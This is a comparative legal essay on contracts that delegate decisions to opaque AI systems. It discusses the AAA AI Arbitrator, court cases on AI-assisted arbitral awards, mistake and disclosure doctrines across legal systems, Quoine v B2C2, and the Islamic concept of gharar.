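Under section 2-305 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted, buyers and sellers who intend to be bound can make a contract for goods without settling the price. If they leave the price to a third person who never sets it, the buyer owes a reasonable price. If they leave it to the seller or the buyer, that party must set it in good faith. The section imposes no general duty to give reasons, and a court will mainly consider whether the price was set honestly and was commercially reasonable.

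The limit is the illusory promise, in which someone appears to make a commitment but can still choose whether to do anything. "I will buy as much coal as I feel like buying" commits the speaker to nothing, so it cannot support a contract. Courts often make such promises enforceable by implying a duty of good faith or reasonable effort, but not always. In *Dumais v. American Golf* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an employer's arbitration agreement because the employer could change it at will. A party deploying an opaque system would run a similar risk if it could change the model, the rules and the scope of the decisions at any time without notice.

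Outside sales law, the usual starting point for decisions by a third party is *Kihlberg v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in the 1870s. An army quartermaster was responsible for determining the distances used to calculate a haulier's pay. His figures were conclusive unless he committed fraud, made a mistake so gross that it implied bad faith, or failed to exercise an honest judgment.

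Arbitrators have even more protection, in line with Proculus's distinction. The Federal Arbitration Act lets a court vacate an award for corruption, bias, serious misconduct in the hearing, or arbitrators exceeding their powers, but not for a mistake of law or fact. The Supreme Court held in 1960 that arbitrators do not have to give a court reasons for their award.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private arbitrations, launched the AI Arbitrator in November 2025. It was at first available only for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, according to *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined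 it with expert-labelled examples. Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025) puts the number of training cases at about 1,400.

Despite its name, the system doesn't issue awards. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and finalises. A case runs as follows:

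1. The claimant agrees to the process, files online and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree.
2. If the respondent declines, the AAA refunds the fee. When the parties' contract already provides for AAA arbitration, the dispute goes ahead under the ordinary rules.
3. Both sides send in written arguments and evidence. The system summarises them, and the parties can check and comment on the summaries.
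4. The system selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. A party can object to the arbitrator for bias or lack of independence, among other reasons, and an objection on those grounds leads to a replacement.
5. The system drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and signs the final version.
6. For ten business days, either party can ask the arbitrator to correct clerical or calculation errors. The arbitrator cannot reconsider the merits.

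A company that signed an ordinary AAA arbitration clause ten years ago has therefore not agreed to the AI Arbitrator, and can still refuse it after a dispute begins. If the other side agrees, it can also choose a version whose award is only advisory. This consent is much stronger than click-through consent because the parties know what will decide the case, on what material and with what powers, and either can refuse without losing access to arbitration.

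The parties' check of the summaries is useful but limited. A builder can see if a summary leaves out her claim for delay, but not if the system gave her site diary very little weight. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, parties never see the system's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't tell whether the human arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. The law firm Travers Smith thinks parties would be interested to know, case by case, whether human review confirmed or overturned the system's decision. Even an overall rate would help. If arbitrators changed the outcome in one case in a hundred, prospective users would learn that they were in practice agreeing to the model's decision, though a low rate could also mean that the drafts were good.

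Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had produced no award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. A respondent who benefits from delay has little reason to choose a faster process. The AAA has since opened the system to two-party, documents-only commercial cases. It says early results show cases finishing 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less. But *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the system had opened to any case, so they seem to come from testing.

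In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) also launched a Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submissions and produces a non-binding decision. A company can use it to see how the system handles a case like its own before agreeing to anything. This improves consent, since few people can rehearse a case before a human arbitrator. The simulator also lets a well-funded party test many versions of its argument and keep the one that works best, so a company that agrees to the process should probably assume that its opponent has practised.

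### Does agreeing to arbitration mean agreeing to a person?

The closest ruling so far is *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a Quebec case in which a care provider and its association claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments from a public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because they had missed a 90-day deadline. The legal authorities central to his reasoning later turned out not to exist, and an AI tool had apparently invented them.

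The Superior Court set the award aside in April 2026 because the arbitrator had in effect delegated his decision. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. An error of law would not have been enough to annul the award, as Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the court held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to decide personally and give reasons.

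That answers the question for parties who chose a human decision-maker but had a machine decide instead, though not for parties who knowingly choose a machine. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* stresses that the court asked whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties chose, and did not treat the use of AI as a ground for annulment in itself. On that approach, a clause that openly names an AI decision-maker would be easier to defend than a human arbitrator's secret use of ChatGPT.

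John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to vacate an arbitration award in favour of the video game company Valve, alleging among other things that an AAA arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case. The court's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the First Amended Petition* ended his challenge in December 2025 without ruling on whether an arbitrator may secretly use AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) explains that the court lacked jurisdiction because the case raised no federal question and the amount in dispute fell short of the $75,000 required for a case between citizens of different states.

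Amy Schmitz, a law professor quoted in the same article, notes that the Federal Arbitration Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. That would favour a clause that lets a machine decide alone, but she considers an award questionable if no human approves it. David Horton, another law professor quoted there, doubts that one hallucinated citation would be enough to overturn an award, because courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning.

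Some legislators would take the choice away from the parties. Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure requires a human arbitrator, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The version of California's Senate Bill 574 discussed in Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* would have barred arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. *AI in ADR* predicts that this would make the AI Arbitrator virtually unusable in the state, and a California Assembly committee's analysis lists the AAA as an opponent of the bill. According to Internet for Lawyers' *California Passes Law Governing Attorney Use of Generative AI* (2026), the legislature approved the bill on September 1, 2026, and it went to the governor for signature.

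A ban makes sense for consumers and employees who cannot negotiate. It is harder to justify for two construction firms that both want a cheap answer to a small dispute, especially if a person reviews the draft. Much also depends on what counts as delegation, since an arbitrator who reads the whole file and then edits a draft has arguably delegated only the writing, while one who reads only the draft has delegated almost the whole decision.

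### A $40,000 claim and a $12,000 award

Suppose the two companies with the AI arbitration clause are a flooring subcontractor and a main contractor. The subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra work: $28,000 for labour, supported by handwritten timesheets, and $12,000 for materials, supported by invoices. Under their contract, a model decides what the extra work was worth, and its figure is final, with no human review. The model awards $12,000 and adds a paragraph saying that it has considered all the evidence.

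The subcontractor can only guess what happened. The model may have accepted the invoices and rejected the labour claim because it gave the timesheets little weight, or because it couldn't read handwriting. Or it may have allowed 30% of everything, and the match with the invoices is a coincidence. The subcontractor would want to respond differently in each case, but can't tell from the award which is true.

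Who ran the model also matters. A model is not a legal person, so a court has to attribute the decision to someone else. The decision looks like a third party's if an independent provider ran the model, but like the main contractor's own if the main contractor ran it, and most of these legal systems then review it more strictly. The table shows how a court would probably approach the award if it treated the clause as a contractual determination rather than as arbitration.

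| | An independent provider ran the model | The main contractor ran the model |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The subcontractor must show that $12,000 is obviously inequitable, or that no specialist could check the result. The court can then set the figure. | The main contractor must show that $12,000 is equitable. If it can't, the court sets the figure. |
| France | The subcontractor must show a gross error. | In a framework contract, the main contractor must justify the amount, and the court can award damages for abuse. |
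| England | The subcontractor must show that the provider materially departed from its instructions. | The court can ask whether the main contractor considered the right matters and reached a result that was reasonably open to it. |
| United States | The subcontractor must show fraud, a mistake gross enough to imply bad faith, or the lack of an honest judgment. | The court can ask whether the main contractor acted in good faith. |

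Suppose an independent surveyor now values the extra work at $34,000. In Germany this could win the subcontractor's case, because it suggests that $12,000 is far outside any fair range. In England, if an independent provider ran the model, the valuation would be almost useless, because a court following *Jones* would not ask whether the figure was right. Processing logs showing that the system never opened the timesheets would help more, if the contract required the system to consider them. But the subcontractor may have no right to see those logs unless it negotiated that right in the contract.

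If a court treated the process as arbitration, the subcontractor would usually be worse off. In the United States it could challenge the decision only on the narrow grounds in the Federal Arbitration Act, and with only $28,000 at stake it would probably have to go to a state court, for the same reason that LaPaglia lost. The subcontractor might argue that a decision no human signed is not an award. The main contractor could then lose the special finality of arbitration, but a court might still enforce the figure as an ordinary contractual determination.

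Under the AAA's actual rules, a person would have signed the award and given at least brief reasons, so the subcontractor would probably learn what happened to its labour claim, but it still could not reopen the merits. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator to testify, so neither could ask her in court how closely she had read the timesheets.

### Deciders who cannot answer questions

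Tests of the result work fairly well for opaque systems because nobody has to explain how the decider reached it. A court can compare $12,000 with a surveyor's valuation, just as a Roman judge could compare Nerva's split with what the partners had put in. But these tests need an independent benchmark, which exists for land, gas and flooring. There is much less agreement about the right bonus for a manager or credit limit for a customer, so a court has to rely more on how the decider reached those decisions.

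Tests that examine how a decision was made assume that somebody can explain the process. *Braganza* requires the decision-maker to have considered relevant matters and excluded irrelevant ones. *Kihlberg* requires an honest judgment, and it is unclear what that would mean for a model. A model with no intentions would always pass if "honest" means only free of deceit, but it might always fail if someone must actually have exercised judgment. Courts could avoid this problem by examining the party that relied on the model. For instance, they could ask whether the main contractor had tested it on handwritten documents and whether anyone looked at the result before adopting it.

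The law already binds people to some decisions by humans who give no reasons but can be held to account in other ways. The accountants in *Jones* gave no reasons, but they could have explained their figure if the contract had required it, and they would have had to defend their work in a negligence claim. American arbitrators need not give reasons either. They are largely immune from negligence claims, which the AAA's rules also exclude, but they must disclose conflicts of interest, and the AAA can remove them for bias or lack of diligence.

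An opaque model offers fewer of these alternatives. It has no conflicts to disclose, but its training data may favour one side. Best Lawyers asks which construction cases the American Arbitration Association (AAA) used and who won them. The association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* concedes that AI does not bring professional responsibility or institutional accountability "in the way a human neutral does", and gives this as the reason a human remains responsible for the award. That seems right, as long as the human actually reviews the case.

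Two companies that prefer not to use a human can still write much of the missing accountability into their contract. They can limit the award to a sum between zero and the amount claimed, freeze the model version, require the provider to keep logs and accept liability for careless testing, and name a surveyor whose valuation replaces the model's figure if the two differ by more than a quarter. The subcontractor would then receive $34,000 instead of $12,000, even if nobody found out what the model had done with the timesheets.

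## Mistake, accepted risk and the duty to speak in civil and common law

A contract that leaves a decision open, as the last section described, can also rest on a false belief. The flooring subcontractor might sign because it thinks the model can read handwriting, then find out that it can't. Whether the subcontractor can get out of the contract depends mainly on whether it knowingly took that risk and whether the other side should have corrected its belief. English and American judges usually expect people to find things out for themselves. French law requires a party that knows something decisive to disclose it, and German law falls in between.

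### Mistake in England and America

In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer agreed to buy a farmer's oats after his manager had received a sample. The trainer wanted old oats, but these were new, and he refused to complete the purchase. A jury found for him, but the appeal judges ordered a new trial because the jury might have considered the wrong question. The sale was binding even if the farmer knew that the trainer thought the oats were old. The trainer could refuse the oats only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats.

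English law therefore gives little help to someone whose mistake doesn't concern the terms. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), a company settled a claim for delay in unloading a ship, relying on an unloading date that its employee had got wrong by eleven days. An employee on the other side noticed and said nothing, and the settlement still stood. By that standard, the subcontractor would have to honour the clause even if the main contractor knew about the subcontractor's mistake, as long as the subcontractor didn't think anyone was promising that the model could read handwriting.

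A contract is hardly easier to escape when both sides share the mistake. In *Great Peace* (2002), salvors hired a ship for at least five days to stand by a damaged vessel. Both sides thought the ships were about 35 miles apart, but the distance was about 410. The salvors cancelled once they found a closer ship, and the Court of Appeal made them pay for the five days because the first ship could still have arrived in time to be useful. The judgment (available on BAILII) limits relief to shared mistakes that make performance impossible, where neither party was at fault or had guaranteed the fact. A model can still make decisions when it is worse than both sides believed, so their shared overestimate of its quality would rarely be enough for relief.

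The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American case law, is more forgiving of mistakes. Under § 152, a contract is voidable if both parties were mistaken about a basic assumption and the mistake materially affects the exchange, unless the party seeking to void it bears the risk of the mistake. If only one party was mistaken, § 153 also requires either that enforcement would be unconscionable or that the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A farmer who had reason to know that his buyer mistook new oats for old might lose under this rule, though a court could still assign the risk to a buyer who had a sample to inspect.

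The classic American case on mistake is *Sherwood v Walker* (1887), which Open Casebook's *Avoidance of Contract / Defects in the Bargaining Process* reproduces. The Walkers sold Sherwood a cow for about $80, as beef, because they thought she was barren. She was pregnant, and a fertile cow of her breed was worth at least $750. The Michigan Supreme Court held that the Walkers could cancel the sale if both sides had believed she was barren. A dissenting judge thought Sherwood had suspected she might breed and had bought her on that chance.

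### Knowing that you don't know

Section 154(b) of the Restatement covers gambles like this and is the mistake rule that matters most for opaque systems. Under it, a party bears the risk of a mistake if she is aware, when she makes the contract, that she has only limited knowledge of the relevant facts "but treats [her] limited knowledge as sufficient".

The Nevada Supreme Court adopted the rule in 2015, according to the American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2017). A developer had agreed to pay millions of dollars for remote land where it planned to build a subdivision. It later argued that both sides had wrongly believed the land had enough access and water rights. But the developer was an experienced buyer, had drafted the contract itself and hadn't done its due diligence. There was also no evidence that the seller had represented that water would be available. The court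 held that the developer had assumed the risk by going ahead with limited knowledge.

In *The Law Of Contracts*, Page calls the same idea "conscious ignorance". A party who knows that she lacks exact knowledge of a material fact isn't mistaken when it turns out worse than she hoped. English law has a similar principle. In a 1988 case about a guarantee for machines that didn't exist, Steyn J gave the example of a man who contracts with minimal knowledge because he thinks it "a good speculative risk".

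Steyn J went further and refused relief to anyone without reasonable grounds for the mistaken belief. Under § 157 of the Restatement, ordinary carelessness doesn't bar relief. An American buyer who never wonders about water may therefore be better off than one who wonders and buys anyway. One explanation for this odd-seeming result is that the second buyer could have asked a question or lowered her offer.

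That justification is weaker when the system is opaque and the affected person has no bargaining power. The phone customer may wonder what goes into her credit score, but the company can refuse to explain it and she can't negotiate. She treats her limited knowledge as sufficient mainly because she needs a phone. A court might still apply § 154(b), but her signature is much weaker evidence of willingness to take the risk than the developer's was.

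By its wording, § 154(b) also applies only when a party knows that she has limited knowledge of the particular facts she is mistaken about. If the two companies know that they don't understand how their AI arbitrator weighs evidence, they accept the risk that it gives little weight to witness statements. But suppose that, when they signed, the system was already ignoring every document longer than fifty pages, and both companies had assumed that it read everything. Because they had no doubt on that point, § 154(b) shouldn't put this risk on them, though a court could still do so under § 154(c) if it thought that reasonable.

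A provider will prefer a broader acceptance of risk, such as "the parties acknowledge that they do not know how the system works". This clause may help the provider, because § 154(a) lets the parties allocate the risk of a mistake by agreement. It wouldn't excuse a provider that had misled the other party, because misrepresentation is a separate ground for avoiding a contract.

The parties may also sincerely disagree about which risks they accepted. Bagchi (2024), in *Consent and Disagreement*, describes a man who signed a contract to buy a property that didn't depend on his getting a mortgage. The pandemic delayed his wife's mortgage application, then she went into hospital with COVID-19 and he missed the closing date. He lost a deposit of more than $180,000. He had never thought his promise covered that situation, but the seller and the court thought it did. Bagchi attributes such disputes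 partly to the different facts each side has. A lender has only the record of a credit applicant's click, not her memory of what she thought she was agreeing to.

Mistake also concerns facts that existed when the parties made the contract, so it offers little protection against a model that changes later and doesn't cover a bad prediction. American courts similarly distinguish accidental omissions from errors of judgment in builders' bids. An Idaho court released a contractor that had accidentally left a $19,741 glass subcontract out of its total. In *Osberg Construction Co. v. City of The Dalles* (1969), a builder decided after bidding that $5,000 was too little to divert a stream, and a federal court treated this as, at most, an error of judgment. A company that wrongly expected an AI arbitrator to rule in its favour has also made an error of judgment.

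### Contracts about uncertain events

Under article 1108 of the French Civil Code, a contract is aleatory when the parties agree that their gains and losses will depend on an uncertain event. An insurer that covers a house against fire has accepted the risk of fire, so it can't plead mistake if the house burns down.

Even so, the event has to be genuinely uncertain. French law gives no effect to a life annuity that depends on the life of someone who is already dead when the contract is made, or who dies within twenty days of the contract from an illness she already had. In *Scott v Coulson* (1903), an English court set aside the sale of a life insurance policy because the insured person had died before the sale and neither side knew it.

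A party who knows facts that affect the odds may also have to share them. Under section 18 of the Marine Insurance Act 1906, as set out in the Irish Statute Book's *Disclosure by assured*, a shipowner must tell the insurer every material circumstance she knows, or ought to know in the ordinary course of business. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer in setting the premium or deciding whether to take the risk. If she leaves one out, the insurer can cancel the policy. Britain has since softened this rule, but the original reason Lord Mansfield gave for it in *Carter v Boehm* (1766) is still persuasive. The insured usually knows the facts that determine the risk, and the insurer has to rely on her.

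This reasoning applies well to a party that deploys an opaque system. A provider that has found a flaw in its arbitrator is much like a shipowner who knows her hull leaks, and it shouldn't be able to treat what its own tests found as part of the uncertainty the other party accepted.

The result of AI arbitration is uncertain for both companies, but they want someone to decide their dispute on the evidence. They paid a fee for this, when they could have tossed a coin for free. So the provider would have a weak case for calling the arbitration a gamble.

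### Silence in the common law

The common law generally lets people keep what they know to themselves, though insurance is an exception. *Culpable Silence* (1998) quotes the French scholar Muriel Fabre-Magnan's description of English law as "traditionally hostile to the imposition of duties of disclosure". American courts have often taken the same view. In *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank* (1942), a bank sold a house without telling the buyer that it had termites. The Massachusetts court refused to hold the bank liable for its silence, reasoning that every seller would then be liable for failing to mention any hidden defect that materially reduced the value.

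The legal scholar Anthony Kronman offered an economic defence of silence in 1978. He argued that people would have less reason to pay for information if they then had to give it away. This defence works for a mining company that surveys land and finds copper, because society gains from the discovery. It works less well for a company that builds a model to find out how much each customer can afford, because that information may mostly move money from the customer to the company.

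The common law does have exceptions. A true statement can be a misrepresentation if what it omits makes it misleading. Clark's *Handbook Of The Law Of Contracts* also distinguishes mere silence from concealing facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of the party concealing them", when good faith requires that party to disclose them. Much of what a lender knows about its own model would fit that description.

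A New York court went beyond the usual exceptions in *Stambovsky v Ackley* (1991). A homeowner had told the press that her house was haunted, then sold it to an out-of-town buyer without mentioning its reputation. The court let the buyer cancel, partly because no inspection would have revealed it. The court noted that exceptions to "buyer beware" had long been made for contagious animals and adulterated food.

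Section 161 of the Restatement turns several exceptions into a general rule, under which silence sometimes counts as a false statement. For instance, a party must disclose a fact if she knows that doing so would correct the other side's mistake about a basic assumption, and if staying silent would fall short of good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing. A court that followed § 161 might well decide the termite case differently. But "reasonable standards of fair dealing" gives the judge wide discretion, and parties in a market where everyone keeps their models secret could argue that secrecy is the standard.

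### The duty to inform in France and Germany

French law allows more scrutiny of whether a party's consent was sound. Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker's *The Law of Contract, the General Regime of Obligations* is the official English translation of the articles that France introduced in 2016 and revised in 2018. Under article 1132, a party can annul a contract because of an excusable mistake about an essential quality of what either side was to provide. Article 1133 defines essential qualities as those that the parties expressly or implicitly agreed on and had in mind when they contracted. It also rules out mistake about a quality if the party accepted a risk about *that* quality.

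French courts developed the last rule in cases about art. A painting sold in 1933 as "attributed to Fragonard" later proved to be genuine, and in 1987 the Court of Cassation refused to annul the sale because both sides had accepted doubt about who painted it. In another case, a couple sold a painting after experts told them it was not by Poussin. The Louvre then exhibited it as a Poussin, and the couple eventually got the sale annulled because they hadn't knowingly taken any risk about who painted it. In a case about an opaque system, a court would have to identify what the parties thought was uncertain, as it would under § 154(b).

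The biggest difference from the common law is the duty to disclose in article 1112-1. A party who knows something of decisive importance to the other's consent must disclose it if the other legitimately doesn't know it or relies on the first party. The information must be directly and necessarily connected with the content of the contract or with who the parties are. The person who complains must prove that the other side had to disclose the information, and the other side must then prove that it did so. The parties can't exclude this duty by contract, so a clause declaring the model confidential wouldn't remove it. Breach can lead to damages, and also to annulment if the silence caused a serious enough mistake or amounted to fraud. Under article 1137, deliberately concealing information one knows to be decisive for the other party is fraud.

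The duty doesn't extend to a party's estimate of what the performance is worth. In a case the Court of Cassation decided in 2000, a woman sold photographs by Édouard Baldus for 1,000 francs each to a buyer who knew they were worth far more. The court held that he had no duty to tell her. The 2018 revision confirmed that keeping such an estimate secret isn't fraud.

The duty to inform in Article 1112-1 also covers only what a party knows. A bank that can't explain its own neural network doesn't breach the duty by failing to explain it. The bank could breach it by hiding that a network makes the decision, or by hiding test results showing that the network often errs. French courts have sometimes required professionals to make inquiries so that they can inform their customers. That would discourage a bank from avoiding tests, but the article itself doesn't clearly require such inquiries.

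Under § 119(2) of the German Civil Code, a party can avoid a contract if she was mistaken about a characteristic that people ordinarily regard as essential. If she does so and the other side neither knew nor should have known about her mistake, she must compensate it under § 122 for losses it suffered by relying on the contract.

Germany also has a doctrine of pre-contractual fault, *culpa in contrahendo*, which Rudolf von Jhering proposed in 1861. It makes a party liable for blameworthy conduct during negotiations. Silence can be blameworthy if the undisclosed fact could defeat the other party's purpose and that party could fairly expect to be told. This is close to Millum and Bromwich's view that a person who asks for consent must disclose what the other would reasonably expect to be told. The German duty is narrower than a duty to reveal everything relevant but much broader than the English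 rule.

### Whose knowledge counts when a program makes the contract?

All these rules depend on what somebody knew, so they are hard to apply when software makes the contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a leading case on this problem.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the orders that kept its market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Quoine's orders for trading bitcoin against ether stopped, and the market gradually emptied. Six days later its software wrongly classified two customers as unable to cover their loans and began buying ether for them at the best available price. The remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program offered ether at 10 bitcoin each when it had too little market data, compared with a normal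 rate of about 0.04. B2C2 sold 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The majority held that the contracts were valid. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court examined the state of mind of Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the program. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept such a price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The court considered the whole period from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, so that B2C2 could not avoid the test if it had discovered an error later and left the program running. It accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program working and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

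The majority also applied *Smith v Hughes*. The customers were wrong about how the exchange would operate, but not about the terms. They had agreed to trade through programs without knowing whether they would make a contract or at what price, and hadn't negotiated a right to review the results.

Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. Such a trader would clearly have thought that the system had broken down, as B2C2's email to Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" showed. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords" and that people don't submit to them unconditionally. The parties could have written a clause about system failures, but he didn't think that omitting one proved they had accepted the risk.

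Lord Mance seems right about accepted risk. A trader who agrees to unpredictable prices hasn't obviously agreed to pay 250 times the market rate because of a password error. But traders need certainty, and B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. His approach would be easier to apply to decisions about pay or credit, where a company can usually correct a mistake without affecting third parties.

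The majority's test relies on B2C2's program being deterministic, so that it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what Boonen had told it to do. The programmer of a neural network doesn't choose its responses this way. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". Courts could sensibly look next at what the deploying party told the system to achieve, found in its tests and learned while the system was running. The Singapore Court of Appeal also treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge, which would help against a lender that suspects a problem and avoids testing for it.

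### A worker paid "based on performance"

Suppose a courier company offers a worker €14 an hour plus a bonus of up to €6 an hour "based on performance". A model sets the bonus each week. The worker knows that she doesn't know how the model measures performance, and she signs anyway. The company hasn't told her that the model also uses how quickly she takes shifts and how often she turns them down to estimate the lowest bonus she will accept without quitting. Her performance alone would earn her a bonus of €5 an hour, but the model predicts that she would stay for €2, so the company pays her €2.

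She accepted uncertainty about how the model would measure her work, such as whether it would give punctuality more weight than the number of deliveries or count a bad week heavily against her. If it had used only her performance and still produced €2, she couldn't rely on mistake in any of these legal systems, although a court might be able to review a figure set by one party. But she didn't know there was a second estimate. The company did, and the missing €3 comes entirely from that estimate.

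She may not need to escape the contract. The company promised a bonus based on performance, so she can claim the missing €3 for every hour she worked. The company will reply that "based on" doesn't mean "based only on". Under § 206 of the Restatement, a court generally prefers the reasonable meaning that goes against whoever supplied the words. She can also rely on *Smith v Hughes* if the company knew that she understood the phrase as a promise to consider nothing else.

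If that fails, she can argue in England and America that the phrase was a half-truth and therefore a misrepresentation. She would usually do better to ask for damages where she can, since cancelling the contract wouldn't give back the hours she has worked.

In France she could also rely on the duty to inform and, if the company deliberately hid the estimate, on fraud. The company's best defence is the exception for valuations, because it could describe the €2 as its private view of what her work was worth. But the model estimated how little she would accept, not what her deliveries were worth. The buyer of the Baldus photographs kept his valuation to himself but didn't mislead the seller about how he had arrived at the price. A German court could reach a similar result through deceit or pre-contractual fault.

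The legal systems differ more if the contract promises only "a bonus of up to €6, set by our system". The company would then have told no half-truth, and English law probably wouldn't have required it to mention the second estimate before she signed. She would have to challenge how it later used its discretion. In America she could try arguing under § 161 that she had assumed her bonus would reflect her work, but a judge might answer that everyone knows employers try to pay as little as they can. French law would still require disclosure if the information was decisive and she legitimately didn't know it.

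Adding one sentence to the contract would remove most of these differences: "The system also considers what pay you are likely to accept." If she signed after reading it, she would have accepted that uncertainty too, even without knowing the model's estimate. The company presumably left the sentence out because it might lead her to ask for more money or look for another job.

The case is harder if nobody designed the model to make the estimate. For example, the company might have set it to minimise pay while keeping resignations below 5% a year, and the model learned to predict what each worker would tolerate. The company could argue that it had nothing to disclose. But the majority in *Quoine* required a programmer to foresee only the type of mistake, not the exact one, and a company that sets this goal can easily foresee that the model will pay less to people who are unlikely to leave.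 If the company didn't foresee this and discovered the pattern in a later audit, it would have to tell French workers who signed after that. A worker who signed before the audit would have a weaker claim for non-disclosure, because the duty to inform concerns what the company knew when she agreed.

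## Gharar: when Islamic law voids a bargain for uncertainty

American and European courts usually hold people to risks they knowingly accepted. Islamic contract law also tolerates a good deal of risk, but it voids some bargains even when both sides understood the risk and wanted to take it. The usual reason is excessive *gharar*, or uncertainty in an exchange, which makes a contract void or defective. Jurists never agreed on a single definition of gharar, and most listed forbidden contracts instead (Sidło, 2019, *Gharar*).

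### The verse, the hadith and the forbidden sales

The Qur'an doesn't mention gharar by name. Verse 4:29 tells believers not to consume one another's property wrongfully, but to trade by mutual consent. Consent is therefore necessary, but it doesn't make every trade rightful. According to Al-Saati's *The Permissible Gharar (Risk) in Classical Islamic Jurisprudence* (2003), the commentator al-Zamakhshari listed gharar contracts alongside theft and gambling as wrongful ways to take property.

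The explicit ban comes from a hadith, a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did, which states that he forbade the gharar sale. A longer version adds the pebble sale. Sidło counts 24 versions in the Sunni collections and traces the earliest to Ibn al-Musayyab, a legal authority in Medina who died around 715, so the rule might have begun as his own opinion. Sidło thinks it may well go back to the Prophet, partly because a later inventor would probably have defined gharar. This is weak evidence, since short legal maxims rarely include definitions, but the law doesn't depend on this argument because the Sunni schools all accept the ban.

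In a pebble sale, the buyer agrees to a price, someone throws a pebble, and the buyer must take whatever it lands on. In a touch sale, he must buy a cloth once he has touched it, even if it is folded and he hasn't looked at it. Jurists also forbid selling a runaway animal. Malik ibn Anas, who died in 795 and founded the Maliki school, gave the example of a lost camel worth 50 dinars that its owner sells for 20. The seller loses 30 dinars if the buyer finds the camel, and the buyer loses 20 if he doesn't.

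### How far a model resembles a pebble

The pebble sale looks a lot like advance agreement to an opaque decision. The buyer promises to accept whatever a process selects, and can't influence the selection or object to it afterwards. A company that agrees to accept an AI arbitrator's final, unexplained award is in much the same position.

But where a pebble lands doesn't depend on what the cloths are worth or what the buyer needs. A good model's output does depend on the evidence, even if nobody can follow how. Islamic law lets people buy through agents. A buyer who sends an experienced friend to choose a cloth doesn't know which one she will get, but she is relying on the friend's judgment rather than luck. An AI arbitrator therefore resembles the pebble only to the extent that its awards don't depend on the merits of the case.

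One side may also be better able to predict the outcome. Neither buyer nor seller can predict where a fairly thrown pebble will land, but a lender that has tested its credit model on thousands of applicants is more like a seller who has practised the throw, because it can predict the model's decisions better than an applicant can.

The timing of the agreement also matters. If the pebble lands first and the buyer then sees the cloth and agrees to buy it, the sale is ordinary. Similarly, a customer who sees an opaque model's price before agreeing to pay it is in a different position from one who promises to pay whatever price the model later sets.

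### The jurists' tests

Rittenberg (2014), in *Gharar in Post-Formative Islamic Commercial Law*, studies six medieval jurists and groups the main uncertainties they discuss into those about the good itself, whether the seller can deliver it, and when. The good may not exist yet, like fruit that hasn't appeared on the tree. Its quantity may be unknown, as when a diver sells his next catch. The price is also uncertain if a seller offers an item for 100 today or 110 in a year and the buyer says "I accept" without choosing.

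Al-Qarafi, a Maliki jurist who died in 1285, distinguished gharar from *jahala*, which is ignorance of the features of a thing known to exist. Buying a bird in the sky involves gharar in his strict sense, because the buyer may never get it. If she buys whatever is in the seller's sleeve, she faces jahala, because she will get something but doesn't know what. Buying a stray camel she has never seen involves both. By this definition the pebble sale is mostly jahala, since the buyer is sure to get a cloth, but al-Qarafi noted that jurists often used the two words interchangeably.

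The courier from the last section, whose contract promises a bonus of up to €6 an hour, faces both problems because she doesn't know whether she will get a bonus in a given week or how large it will be. She also doesn't know how the model works, but that is a separate matter because she isn't buying or selling the model's reasoning.

Not all uncertainty voids a contract. The Sudanese jurist al-Siddiq al-Darir set out four conditions in a doctoral thesis approved in 1967. Afridi, in *Recalibrating Takāful’s Compass to Mālikī Sources*, describes them as his own synthesis of the views of several schools. Gharar voids a contract only if:

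- **It is excessive.** People may buy a house without seeing its foundations, or a lined coat without seeing the lining.
- **The contract is an exchange.** A gift can usually include more uncertainty than a sale.
- **It affects the main object.** A farmer may sell a pregnant cow, but not the unborn calf by itself.
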